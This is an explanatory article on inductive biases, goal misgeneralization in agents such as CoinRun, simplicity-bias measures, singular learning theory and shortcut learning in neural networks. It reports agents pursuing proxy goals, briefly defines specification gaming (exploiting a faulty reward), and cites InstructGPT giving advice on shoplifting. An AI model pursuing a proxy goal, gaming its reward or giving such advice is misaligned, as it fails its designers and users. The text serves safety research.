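# Inductive biases and whether a trained model learns the intended goal or a proxy

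## How training data can fit both an intended goal and a proxy

In machine learning, an inductive bias is anything other than the data that makes a learning method prefer one solution over others that also fit the data. The term covers a neural network's architecture, the optimiser that adjusts its weights, its training objective and any earlier training. Inductive biases matter to AI safety because training data often fit more than one goal. Even when a system behaves just as its designers want throughout training, its behaviour can be equally compatible with another goal that earns the same reward.

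The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform video game. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the far right. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels of this game and then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents got past the obstacles as well as before, but they kept running right to the end of the level, often missing the coin and picking it up only when they happened to run into it.

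Shah, Varma and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) repeated the experiment at DeepMind and got the same behaviour with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run, such as the initial weights). When they made the coin invisible, the agent's score barely changed, which is fairly strong evidence that the coin did not affect how the agent moved.

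"Reach the end of the level" does not fully describe what the agent learned instead. Each agent in the original study has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Koch and colleagues examined the two separately in a later version of their paper. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. They then replaced the end wall with one that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor that followed the estimate would have stopped there. In all 114 cases where the agent got that far, it walked through the wall and kept going. The critic had learned "get to the wall" and the actor had learned "keep moving right" from the same training levels, and neither goal involves the coin.

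A small change to the training levels removed much of the problem. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin in a random place in 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of levels. Agents trained with more of these levels ran past the coin less often, though they died or got stuck more often. Judging by the published chart, 2 per cent cut the rate of running past the coin to roughly a third of what it had been. In the replication, Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of every training level, and the resulting agents found coins anywhere in the level. Levels like these are disambiguating examples, meaning training cases in which the two goals call for different behaviour.

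A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what an agent observes. The reward is a number that the agent receives as it acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The intended goal is what the designers want the system to pursue, both in training and afterward. A proxy goal is a different goal that earns about the same reward in training but requires different behavior elsewhere. In CoinRun, the intended goal is to reach the coin, and a proxy goal is to reach the right-hand end of the level. Moving the coin is a distribution shift, a change between the situations seen in training and those met later. Goal misgeneralization happens when a system stays capable in new conditions but pursues a proxy goal, even though the training reward was correct.

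"Goal" here describes behaviour. Koch and colleagues say that an agent has a goal when this description helps predict what the agent does, and they do not assume that the network explicitly represents the goal.

Image classifiers can have the same problem, with features instead of goals. Shah and colleagues cite a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. All its training photographs of wolves had snow in them, so it learned to answer "wolf" whenever there was snow. Snow is a shortcut feature, meaning that it predicts the right answer in training but not reliably elsewhere. The animal's appearance is a core feature, which still predicts the right answer after conditions change.

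### Wrong goals, wrong rewards and lost skills

If the designers of CoinRun had rewarded the agent for touching the right-hand wall, running past the coin would have been what they asked for. The mistake would be in the reward, and better generalization would not fix it. Researchers call exploiting such mistakes specification gaming. They can usually distinguish it from misgeneralization by the agent's score. As Koch and colleagues point out, an agent that exploits a faulty reward scores highly on it, while a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on the reward that trained it.

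In real cases, it can be hard to tell whether the feedback was correct but also fit a proxy, or was itself wrong. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. Perhaps the human raters had mostly seen innocent questions, so giving an informative answer earned the same approval as pursuing the intended goal. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness, and they may have preferred such answers, in which case the feedback itself was wrong. Shah and colleagues asked one of the model's developers, who guessed that the ratings on harmful questions were noisy, but they left the case undecided.

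A loss of capability looks different because the agent does not head anywhere in particular. Langosco, Koch and colleagues give an example from CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. When they alter the contrast of the images the agent receives, its skills no longer transfer.

An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that loses its skills. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which did little harm. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following, incurred repeated penalties, and did far worse than if it had moved at random. It could have detected the problem, because its observations included the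 penalties, and its skill at navigating only made the result worse.

Koch and colleagues also turned the distinction into a calculation that compares how well two models explain an agent's path. In one, the agent seeks some target; in the other, it maps each observation to a fixed response. They tested the calculation on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of goal-seeking to a path that headed reliably for a target's old location, and 0.07 to one that mostly wandered at random. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so in practice researchers judge by watching the agent. The calculation also does not check whether the system could still achieve the intended goal in the new setting with a little further tuning. Shah and colleagues require this, and would otherwise count the case as a failure of capability.

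### Why every learner needs a bias

How much can training data leave open? Shah and colleagues work through a case small enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice by putting a weight on each of three features: cost (*c*), number of stops (*s*) and flying at night (*n*). Twice it has seen her choose a non-stop night flight over alternatives with one stop. Simplified, those two bookings imply only this:

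- 3*c* ≥ *s*
- *n* ≥ *c* + *s*
- *c* + *n* ≥ *s*

Alice's real weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes paying, strongly dislikes stops and dislikes night flights. These weights satisfy all the conditions, but so do (1, −5, 2), which would mean she enjoys both paying and flying at night. The assistant in the example learns the second set, predicts her past choices perfectly, and books her the worst flight on offer.

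An inductive bias is whatever picks one weighting out of all those that fit the training data. For example, a programmer could require the weight on cost to be negative, since few people like to pay more. That rule excludes (1, −5, 2) but still allows (−1, −5, 2), so Alice could still end up on night flights she hates.

When several policies do equally well in training, or nearly so, nobody writes down a rule for which one the neural network will learn. That depends on the architecture, the optimiser and other parts of the training setup, and partly on chance. Shah and colleagues say that inductive bias and random effects, such as the initial weights, determine which of two functions the network learns when both perform well on the training data.

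A learner with no such preferences, which went by the data alone, could not learn anything about situations the data do not cover. Tom Mitchell argued this in a 1980 report on the need for biases in learning. Gordon and desJardins, in a later survey, quote his definition of a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. Suppose a learner has to answer yes or no in each of a finite number of situations, and keeps every possible function that agrees with its training data. In any situation the data do not cover, exactly half of these functions give yes and half give no, because each function that gives yes can be paired with one that gives no there and is otherwise identical. More data rule out more functions, but those that remain still split evenly on any situation outside the data.

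Treating a new case like the old cases it most resembles does not avoid the difficulty. In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved the ugly duckling theorem, which counts every possible grouping of *n* objects as a property, giving 2ⁿ properties. For any two different objects, exactly half of the groupings include both or leave both out, and the other half separate them. By this measure, a duckling resembles a swan exactly as much as one swan resembles another. Similarity is informative only when some properties count more than others, and giving them more weight is a bias. In CoinRun, a level with the coin in the middle resembles the training levels in having both a coin to collect and a right-hand end to reach, and the levels themselves do not determine which resemblance counts.

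So "does this system have an inductive bias?" is not an interesting question. Every system that generalizes at all has one.

### When the choice falls to the bias

Koch and colleagues propose plausible necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization, which they say are by no means sufficient. Two of them concern training. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that survive a shift; otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of moves and is simply incompetent after the shift. There must also be a proxy that approximately tracks the reward in training. After the shift, the proxy must diverge from the reward, or the misgeneralization would not be observable.

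They also think the two training conditions are very easy to meet, because almost any real-world task calls for varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. They conclude that whether goal misgeneralization occurs depends mostly on whether the model's inductive biases make it likely to learn a proxy that later diverges from the intended goal. They suggest that the CoinRun model learned "move right" because the actions it requires are simple, and models learned other proxies in their maze and key-collecting experiments. Their conclusion rests on how common the conditions are, and they did not measure how much of the outcome bias accounts for. Their 2 per cent result shows that the data can also matter a good deal, even when very few training examples distinguish the goal from the proxy.

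The word "approximately" matters in the condition about proxies, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes it precise. Scale the reward so that the total in any level lies between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can reduce the agent's reward. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops near the optimum, say within ε of it. If α ≤ ε, training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy. Now suppose that after deployment, pursuing the proxy loses more than some amount *C* in each of a share β of levels. The same policy then loses more than β*C* on average, and β may be close to 1.

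At α = 0.02, a CoinRun agent that ignored the coin entirely would lose at most 2 per cent of the attainable reward, yet most of the failures disappeared. Either training got closer to the optimum than such an agent would, or the agent's biases favoured the coin once the data gave any reason to prefer it. We cannot tell which from the theorem, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they characterise the possibility of goal misgeneralization and do not model inductive bias.

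A model can also learn a proxy when the training data contains evidence that distinguishes it from the intended goal. Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent earns reward for apples, loses reward when monsters attack and can pick up shields for protection. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. It kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone, even though apples had earned it reward in training and shields never had. In short episodes, overvaluing shields reduced the agent's reward too little for training to correct it. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved as intended.

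Results like these make it easy to confuse three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a bias exists, which follows from the counting argument and holds for every learner. A stronger claim is that the bias favours the intended goal on average. This is an empirical claim about many training runs, and it means little unless the tasks and shifts being averaged over are specified. The strongest claim is that the bias ensures the model learns the intended goal. This requires a proof or a bound on what the training method will produce, and no number of successful runs can establish it.

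In CoinRun, when every coin was at the end of the level, the learner's bias worked against the intended goal. When coins were spread over the last fifth of the level, a policy that pursued coins only in that region would have fitted the training levels perfectly, but the agents generalized to coins everywhere, so the bias favoured the intended goal. This result is an average over ten seeds in one game, for one kind of shift, so it does not guarantee the same outcome for another seed, let alone for a coin of a different colour.

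Shah and colleagues expected inductive biases to make one of the two goals much more likely in practice, but said their account could not predict which. The question is still open, and Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, returned to small agents in toy mazes to look for rules that would predict which goal an agent learns.

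## What simplicity bias is and how it is measured

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn functions that are simple by some stated measure. Koch and colleagues appealed to it when they attributed "move right" to its simplicity. The measure has to be stated because researchers use several, and two of them can rank the same pair of functions in opposite orders.

### Measures of simplicity

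The description length of a function, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. No algorithm can calculate it in general, so researchers use compression as a stand-in. They list the function's outputs over a fixed set of inputs and apply Lempel-Ziv compression, which builds a dictionary of recurring patterns. A function counts as simple if its dictionary is small. The method can miss regularities. For example, it barely compresses the binary digits of pi, although a short program can print them.

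Frequency is a measure borrowed from signal processing. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) evaluate a network on a grid of inputs, decompose the result into waves, and average the frequencies, weighting each by the size of its wave. A function whose output varies slowly across the grid gets a low score.

Sensitivity is how readily a network's output changes when its input changes slightly. One measure, the critical sample ratio, is the share of inputs that have a close neighbour for which the network gives a different answer.

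Parameter norm is the overall size of the weights, for example the sum of their squares. Weight decay, a common addition to training, penalises it. But different weights can compute the same function, so the same function can have different norms. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Doubling all the weights into such a unit and halving those out of it changes the norm but not the function. Comparing functions by norm therefore requires using the smallest norm that produces each function.

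Other researchers have measured the bias from the behaviour of trained models, for instance by how close a classifier's decision boundary is to a straight line. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) objects that such tests rely on carefully controlled datasets, and proposes a frequency-based measure for image models instead.

Two measures of simplicity can rank the same pair of functions in opposite orders. A row of 20 switches has 1,048,576 possible settings. Function A returns yes when an odd number of switches are on, and function B returns yes only for 1,000 settings picked at random. A is far simpler by description length, because it can be written in about ten characters in a common programming language. A program for B has to store the list of 1,000 settings, which for almost any such list takes more than 11,000 bits. But B is far simpler by sensitivity,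 which is how often the output changes when one randomly chosen switch is flipped. A's output changes every time, while B's changes less than once in 500 flips on average.

Teney and colleagues trained networks on three relatives of function A. The networks had to add up some whole numbers, divide the sum by *M*, and say whether the remainder was in the lower part of its range. The three versions used *M* = 10, 7 and 4, and the answer alternates faster as *M* gets smaller. A standard ReLU network solved only the version with *M* = 10. It could fit the training data perfectly on the other two but failed on new inputs. Frequency predicts this result, but description length in an ordinary programming language does not, because all three rules are about equally short to write down.

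### Why random weights give simple functions

In a given architecture, each setting of the weights produces a function, and many settings produce the same function. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) asked how often each function comes up when the weights are random.

Their main test used a small network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and a single yes-or-no output. Seven binary inputs make 128 cases, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them. If all functions were equally likely, ten billion random weight settings would almost certainly each produce a different function. In the actual samples, some functions appeared many times. The *r*-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(89*r*),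 which makes the most common one about 1 per cent. Extending this curve to all possible functions gives probabilities spanning 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolation, because ten billion samples provide little information about functions much rarer than one in ten billion.

The common functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a bound that Dingle and colleagues had derived for input-output maps in general:

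P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

Here P(*f*) is the probability that random weights give the function *f*, *K*(*f*) is the approximate description length of *f*, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the map but not on *f*. Each extra bit of description length divides the upper bound on P(*f*) by 2^*a*.

Bounds of this kind follow from a counting argument. If a function comes up once in a thousand draws, at most a thousand functions can be that common. Anyone who knows the map could in principle rank all the functions by probability and identify this one by its position in the first thousand, which takes about ten bits to write down. The function therefore has a description of about ten bits plus the bits needed to describe the map. So if the map is simple, a common function must have a short description.

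The bound only limits how common complex functions can be, so a map could satisfy it and have no bias at all, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence that neural networks are biased comes from the sampling. Valle Pérez and colleagues also sampled weights for a larger image network and recorded how it labelled 1,000 photographs. The probability of a labelling correlated closely with its critical sample ratio. In the small network, a function's probability also correlated with the length of its shortest logical expression. The complexity measures correlated with one another but did not all detect the same regularities. Which of them best captures the regularity of real-world tasks remains an open question.

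A bias towards simple functions can also be too weak to matter. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so simple functions dominate only if the probability of each function falls fast enough with complexity to offset that growth. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, examined ten-layer networks with unusually large random weights. In these networks, any given simple function was still much more likely than any given complex one, but not by enough to offset the greater number of complex functions.

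### Whether gradient descent samples in the same way

The usual way to train a large network is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), rather than drawing weights at random until some fit. SGD starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on small batches of examples. SGD could in principle favour quite different functions from those that random weights favour.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the functions that training finds with the Bayesian posterior, which here means the distribution of functions obtained by drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit the training data. They trained a network on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell odd from even, stopped once it made no training errors, and recorded its answers on 100 further digits. They counted each possible set of 100 answers as a function, so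 about 10³⁰ functions fitted the training data. They repeated the training a million times from different random weights and drew a million samples from an estimate of that posterior.

The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability under both methods, and the two probabilities for a given function typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the posterior samples. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for image, text and radar data and for several variants of SGD. They conclude that most of the inductive bias is present before training. Their informal explanation is that gradient descent finds a function more easily if it takes up a large region of weight space.

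Some of their results limit this conclusion. With 20 per cent of the training labels randomised, the functions that both methods found still made up 99.3 per cent of the posterior but only 24.3 per cent of the optimiser's runs, and the optimiser's average error was 13.4 per cent, against 5.8 per cent for the posterior. So the close match seems to depend on the bias being very strong. The optimiser's settings also matter. In one series of runs, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 examples raised the average error from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent, although the posterior does not depend on batch size.

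Another objection is that Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process, an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, instead of sampling random networks. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that such results do not directly apply to practical networks.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, sampled real networks using a method called Guess and Check, which draws random weights until the network makes no training errors. The resulting networks generalized worse than those trained with SGD. The method is so slow that they could use at most 32 training examples and two classes. Yang and colleagues estimated the distribution of weights with techniques from molecular dynamics and used larger datasets. They mostly found that typical well-fitting networks generalized at least as well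 as trained ones.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They built networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, which allowed them to estimate how many of the networks that fit the training data reach each level of test accuracy. With 30 training digits, the typical fitting network recognised 28.5 per cent of new digits, while full-batch gradient descent on the same digits reached 58.7 per cent. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 per cent, so the gap fell from about 30 points to 13.5. In a deeper network, however, the gap grew from 8.3 points at 300 examples to 12.6 at 600. Even at 600 examples, gradient descent contributed something that randomly sampling fitting networks did not. These results can't be assumed to carry over to large models with ordinary weights.

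Theoretical results are also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a simplified setting, Guess and Check generalizes worse as networks get wider and better as they get deeper. It also proves that Guess and Check does worse than gradient descent for wide networks.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than "SGD is a Bayesian sampler", namely that the architecture accounts for much of the bias when the bias is strong and data are plentiful, and the optimiser adds to it. These experiments also provide little evidence about proxies, because their test images come from the same source as the training images. A classifier that relied on a shortcut feature would do well on such a test as long as the feature still predicted the label.

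### How the bias depends on the architecture

If the bias is largely present before training, changing the architecture should change it. Teney and colleagues tested this by drawing random weights for many architectures and measuring the frequency, polynomial order and compressibility of the resulting functions.

The complexity of the functions depended strongly on the activation function, the non-linear step that each unit applies to its input. Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, greater depth or larger weights made the functions much more complex. So whether a small parameter norm is associated with simplicity depends on the architecture.

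Other components also shifted the bias. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard range, removed the effect of weight size for every activation function. Residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass its non-linear step, lowered complexity to some of the lowest levels seen. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity, while width had no effect.

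Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, its outputs looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was useless in practice. The ReLU network had failed on the remainder tasks, but some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions once the researchers tuned the scale of the signals. When a task offered both a colour and a digit as clues, tuning the scale also affected which one the network relied on. A good match in complexity was not enough, since some activation functions failed at every scale.

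Teney and colleagues tested whether these networks stay close to the kind of function they start from. They started gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture biased towards simple ones, and training did not end in a complex solution. This suggests that the architecture affects the starting function and the learned one separately.

The effect extends to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Teney and colleagues generated sequences from untrained copies of GPT-2 and found them fairly compressible. Replacing the model's standard activation function with tanh or sine made the sequences more complex, while ReLU made them simpler. Bhattamishra and colleagues found in 2022 that transformers are more biased towards simplicity than LSTMs, an older design for sequences. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) automatically searches for new activation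 functions that improve generalization after training.

The claim that neural networks prefer simple functions therefore applies to commonly used designs. Teney and colleagues suspect that these designs became popular because their bias suits real-world data.

### Singular learning theory

Counting random weights works for small networks and short lists of answers. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, provides a formula for how a Bayesian posterior divides its probability between competing solutions as data accumulate. For a solution with average loss *L* per example, after *n* examples, the posterior weight is roughly

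exp(−*nL*) × *n*^(−λ)

The first factor rewards fit, and the second penalises complexity by an amount that depends on λ, the learning coefficient. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the best is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so a larger λ means that this volume shrinks faster as ε decreases.

An example with two weights, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1, shows what the learning coefficient λ measures. If the loss is *a*² + *b*², only *a* = *b* = 0 gives zero loss, and the settings with a loss below 0.0001 fill an area of about 0.0003. If the loss is *a*²*b*², any setting with either weight at zero gives zero loss, and the settings with a loss below 0.0001 fill an area of about 0.22, some 700 times as large. λ is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second, though both have two weights. In this theory, a simple solution is one with a small λ, which need not have few parameters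 (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*).

The penalty *n*^(−λ) follows from the definition. With *n* examples, the data provide little evidence for choosing between settings whose average losses differ by less than about 1/*n*, so the relevant volume is the one at ε = 1/*n*, which is proportional to *n*^(−λ).

Now suppose that one training example in a thousand is disambiguating, and that on each of these the intended solution gives the right answer about 2.7 times as much probability as the proxy does. Its loss on these examples is then one nat lower (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms), so its average loss is 0.001 nats lower. Suppose also that the intended solution's λ is 5 higher than the proxy's. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the intended solution is then 0.001*n* − 5 ln *n*.

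| Training examples | Gain from better fit (0.001*n*) | Penalty for complexity (5 ln *n*) | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5.0 | 42.6 | about 2 × 10¹⁶ to 1 for the proxy |
| 50,000 | 50.0 | 54.1 | about 60 to 1 for the proxy |
| 54,500 | 54.5 | 54.5 | about even |
| 60,000 | 60.0 | 55.0 | about 150 to 1 for the intended solution |
| 100,000 | 100.0 | 57.6 | about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 1 for the intended solution |

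The intended solution overtakes the proxy at about 54,500 examples, of which about 55 are disambiguating. More data increases the proxy's lead up to 5,000 examples, and the later switch to the intended solution is abrupt. The formula omits some smaller terms, including each solution's prior probability. If the proxy's prior probability were 100 times the intended solution's, the crossover would come about 5,000 examples later.

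If the training data contain no disambiguating examples, the two solutions have equal loss and there is no crossover. *Patterning* (2026) explains that the solution with the lower λ is then favored. The odds in its favor grow with the amount of data. If the two λs differ by 5, each doubling of the data multiplies the odds by 32. In CoinRun with every coin at the end of the level, adding more such levels would only increase the odds of whichever goal had the lower λ.

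A similar trade-off appears outside Bayesian theory. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as compression, which aims to minimize the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data when encoded using that hypothesis. A more complex feature reduces this total once there are enough data for its better predictions to save more length than its description adds. On a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the order the theory predicts.

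Watanabe's result describes a Bayesian posterior, and gradient descent need not follow it. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) argues that there is little reason in advance to expect SGD-like methods to prefer solutions with a low λ. Plain gradient descent can depart from the posterior by getting stuck in a local minimum, where no small change to the weights improves the loss. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that this cannot happen in the Bayesian setting, because there is always some noise to move the weights out. In the example above, a network that settled on the proxy early in training could stay there well past 54,500 examples.

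Some results partly link the two. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) showed that SGD with a constant step size first moves to an optimum and then bounces around it, and that with suitable settings the bouncing approximates a posterior. This describes the neighbourhood of one optimum but does not explain which optimum training reaches. Current work often has the same limit. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) studies a Bayesian model confined to the neighbourhood of a point on the training path, which helps to describe the solution that training found but does not explain why training found it.

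*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the formula to reinforcement learning by replacing loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. This brings the result closer to agents like those in CoinRun, but it is still about a posterior. Levine notes that even if a learner followed the posterior exactly, the theory does not establish that the solution with the smallest λ is the intended one rather than a shortcut.

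### Simplicity depends on the description language

Description length depends on the programming language. A program written in one language can run in another with an interpreter, so changing the language changes any description length by at most the length of the interpreter. This difference hardly matters for very complex functions, but it can determine which of two goals counts as simpler, because their description lengths may differ by less than the interpreter's length.

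In a one-dimensional version of CoinRun, which of two goals is simpler depends on what the agent's buttons do, even though the goals stay the same. If one button moves the agent left and the other moves it right, "move right" means always pressing the same button, while "go to the coin" requires working out which side the coin is on. If the buttons instead move the agent towards or away from the coin, "go to the coin" means always pressing the same button, and "move right" requires working out where the coin is.

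The form of the input matters in the same way. Levine considers a learner that copies expert play in a one-dimensional coin game. If its policy is linear (a weighted sum of its inputs), whether it follows the coin or just moves right depends on how the inputs are encoded, not on the random initial weights. Whether this also holds for ordinary networks of finite width is an open question.

How simple a function is for a neural network depends on the architecture, just as description length depends on the programming language. The remainder rules above are short in any ordinary programming language but hard for a standard ReLU network to learn, though some networks with other activation functions can learn them. The learning coefficient also depends on the architecture, because it measures volume in weight space, and the same function can have a different volume in another architecture.

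So the claim that an intended goal is simpler than a proxy has no definite meaning until someone specifies the measure of simplicity, including the language or the architecture and inputs it depends on. For example, "Do what the designers want" is a short instruction in English for a reader who already knows what designers are and what wanting is. For a learner without those concepts, the description would have to include them and would therefore be longer.

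## Why gradient training often picks the shortcut feature

In the wolf and husky example, snow can predict the training labels as well as the animal's appearance does, so the data don't favor either feature. Networks trained by gradient descent still tend to rely on features like the snow, sometimes even when the core feature predicts the labels better.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from its input, and it covers whatever makes the network more likely to use the feature than predictivity alone would justify.

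They generated data in which they could set a feature's predictivity and availability independently. Each example had a label of 1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of the core number matched the label 90 per cent of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matched it at most that often. To build a 100-dimensional input, they multiplied each number by its own random direction and scale factor, then added the results. A larger scale factor makes a feature more available without changing its predictivity.

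Some reliance on the shortcut can be optimal in such data, so Hermann and colleagues compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier. They called the network's excess reliance its shortcut bias and measured it on a scale from −1 to 1. When the two features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the features differed enough in scale, networks preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and in one such case the bias was 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear models had almost none, but networks with just one hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units did show the bias.

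Hermann and colleagues found the same thing with images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to predict the label. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even though the square was more predictive. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land or water backgrounds. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds whose background didn't match their type fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Covering parts of the background or removing its colour raised accuracy, which suggests that backgrounds are highly available partly because they fill so much of the picture.

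Hermann and colleagues derived a rule for how a feature's scale and predictivity trade off in very wide two-layer ReLU networks. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger *a*μ, where *a* is the feature's scale factor and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations. μ rises with predictivity, from about 1.04 at a predictivity of 0.85 to about 1.28 at 0.9. The network is therefore more sensitive to a feature with a predictivity of 0.85 than to one with 0.9 if the first feature's scale factor is at least 1.24 times the second's.

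The derivation assumes that the examples in each class lie close together, and it uses a quadratic approximation of the network's kernel. The difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative, so the rule gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

### Networks that ignore the harder feature

In the experiments above, networks gave the shortcut too much weight. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues had earlier found networks that used only the shortcut (*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, 2020).

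Their main dataset had 50 input coordinates, each of which predicted the label perfectly. A single threshold separated the classes on one coordinate, but each of the others required four because the classes alternated in five bands. After training, they shuffled the values of some coordinates between examples and checked whether the network still ranked positive examples above negative ones, scoring 1.0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. Shuffling the single-threshold coordinate reduced the score to 0.5, while shuffling all the banded coordinates left it at 1.0, even when there were 249 of them.

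Neither network size nor the amount of data explains this result. When Shah, Tamuly and colleagues removed the simple coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the banded ones and reached 100 per cent accuracy.

The same pattern occurred in composite images, each with a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when it had only the photographs.

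They then changed the data so that the simple coordinate predicted only 95 per cent of labels, while each banded coordinate (now with seven bands) still predicted all of them. The networks still used only the simple coordinate and got about 95 per cent of test examples right. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other optimiser settings did not help. Training accuracy was above 98 per cent, so the networks must have fitted many of the exceptions in a way that did not carry over to new data, presumably by memorising them.

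Shah, Tamuly and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. After a fixed number of training steps, the weights on a linear coordinate are larger than those on a three-band coordinate by a factor of roughly the square root of the input dimension. The proof assumes large batches, small initial weights and hinge loss. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues noted that earlier demonstrations had used semi-synthetic data because features had no general definition, and they aimed to establish the bias more rigorously for these networks.

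### Gradient starvation

The loss function is one reason gradient training often picks the shortcut feature. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is log(1 + e^(−*m*)). The margin *m* is the network's score multiplied by the true label, so it is positive when the prediction is correct. An example's influence on the next update is proportional to 1/(1 + e^*m*), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but only 0.0067 at a margin of 5. If the network learns the shortcut first and reaches a margin of 5 on most examples, those examples contribute about 75 times less to learning every other feature than they did at the start.

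*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues extended the idea to features of different strengths in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them, and the network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, another optimiser and a different architecture did not restore the curved boundary.

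*Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks* defines feature *i* as starving feature *j* if making *i* stronger reduces the network's response to *j* at the end of training, rather than only delaying it. The paper proves that this occurs when two features of different strengths are coupled, meaning that some training examples contain both. The proof covers two-class problems with cross-entropy loss and weight decay. It assumes that the coupling is weak and that the network is so wide that its output is effectively a linear function of its weights. "Features" here are mathematical directions in the network's response to the training data, which need not match anything a person would recognise.

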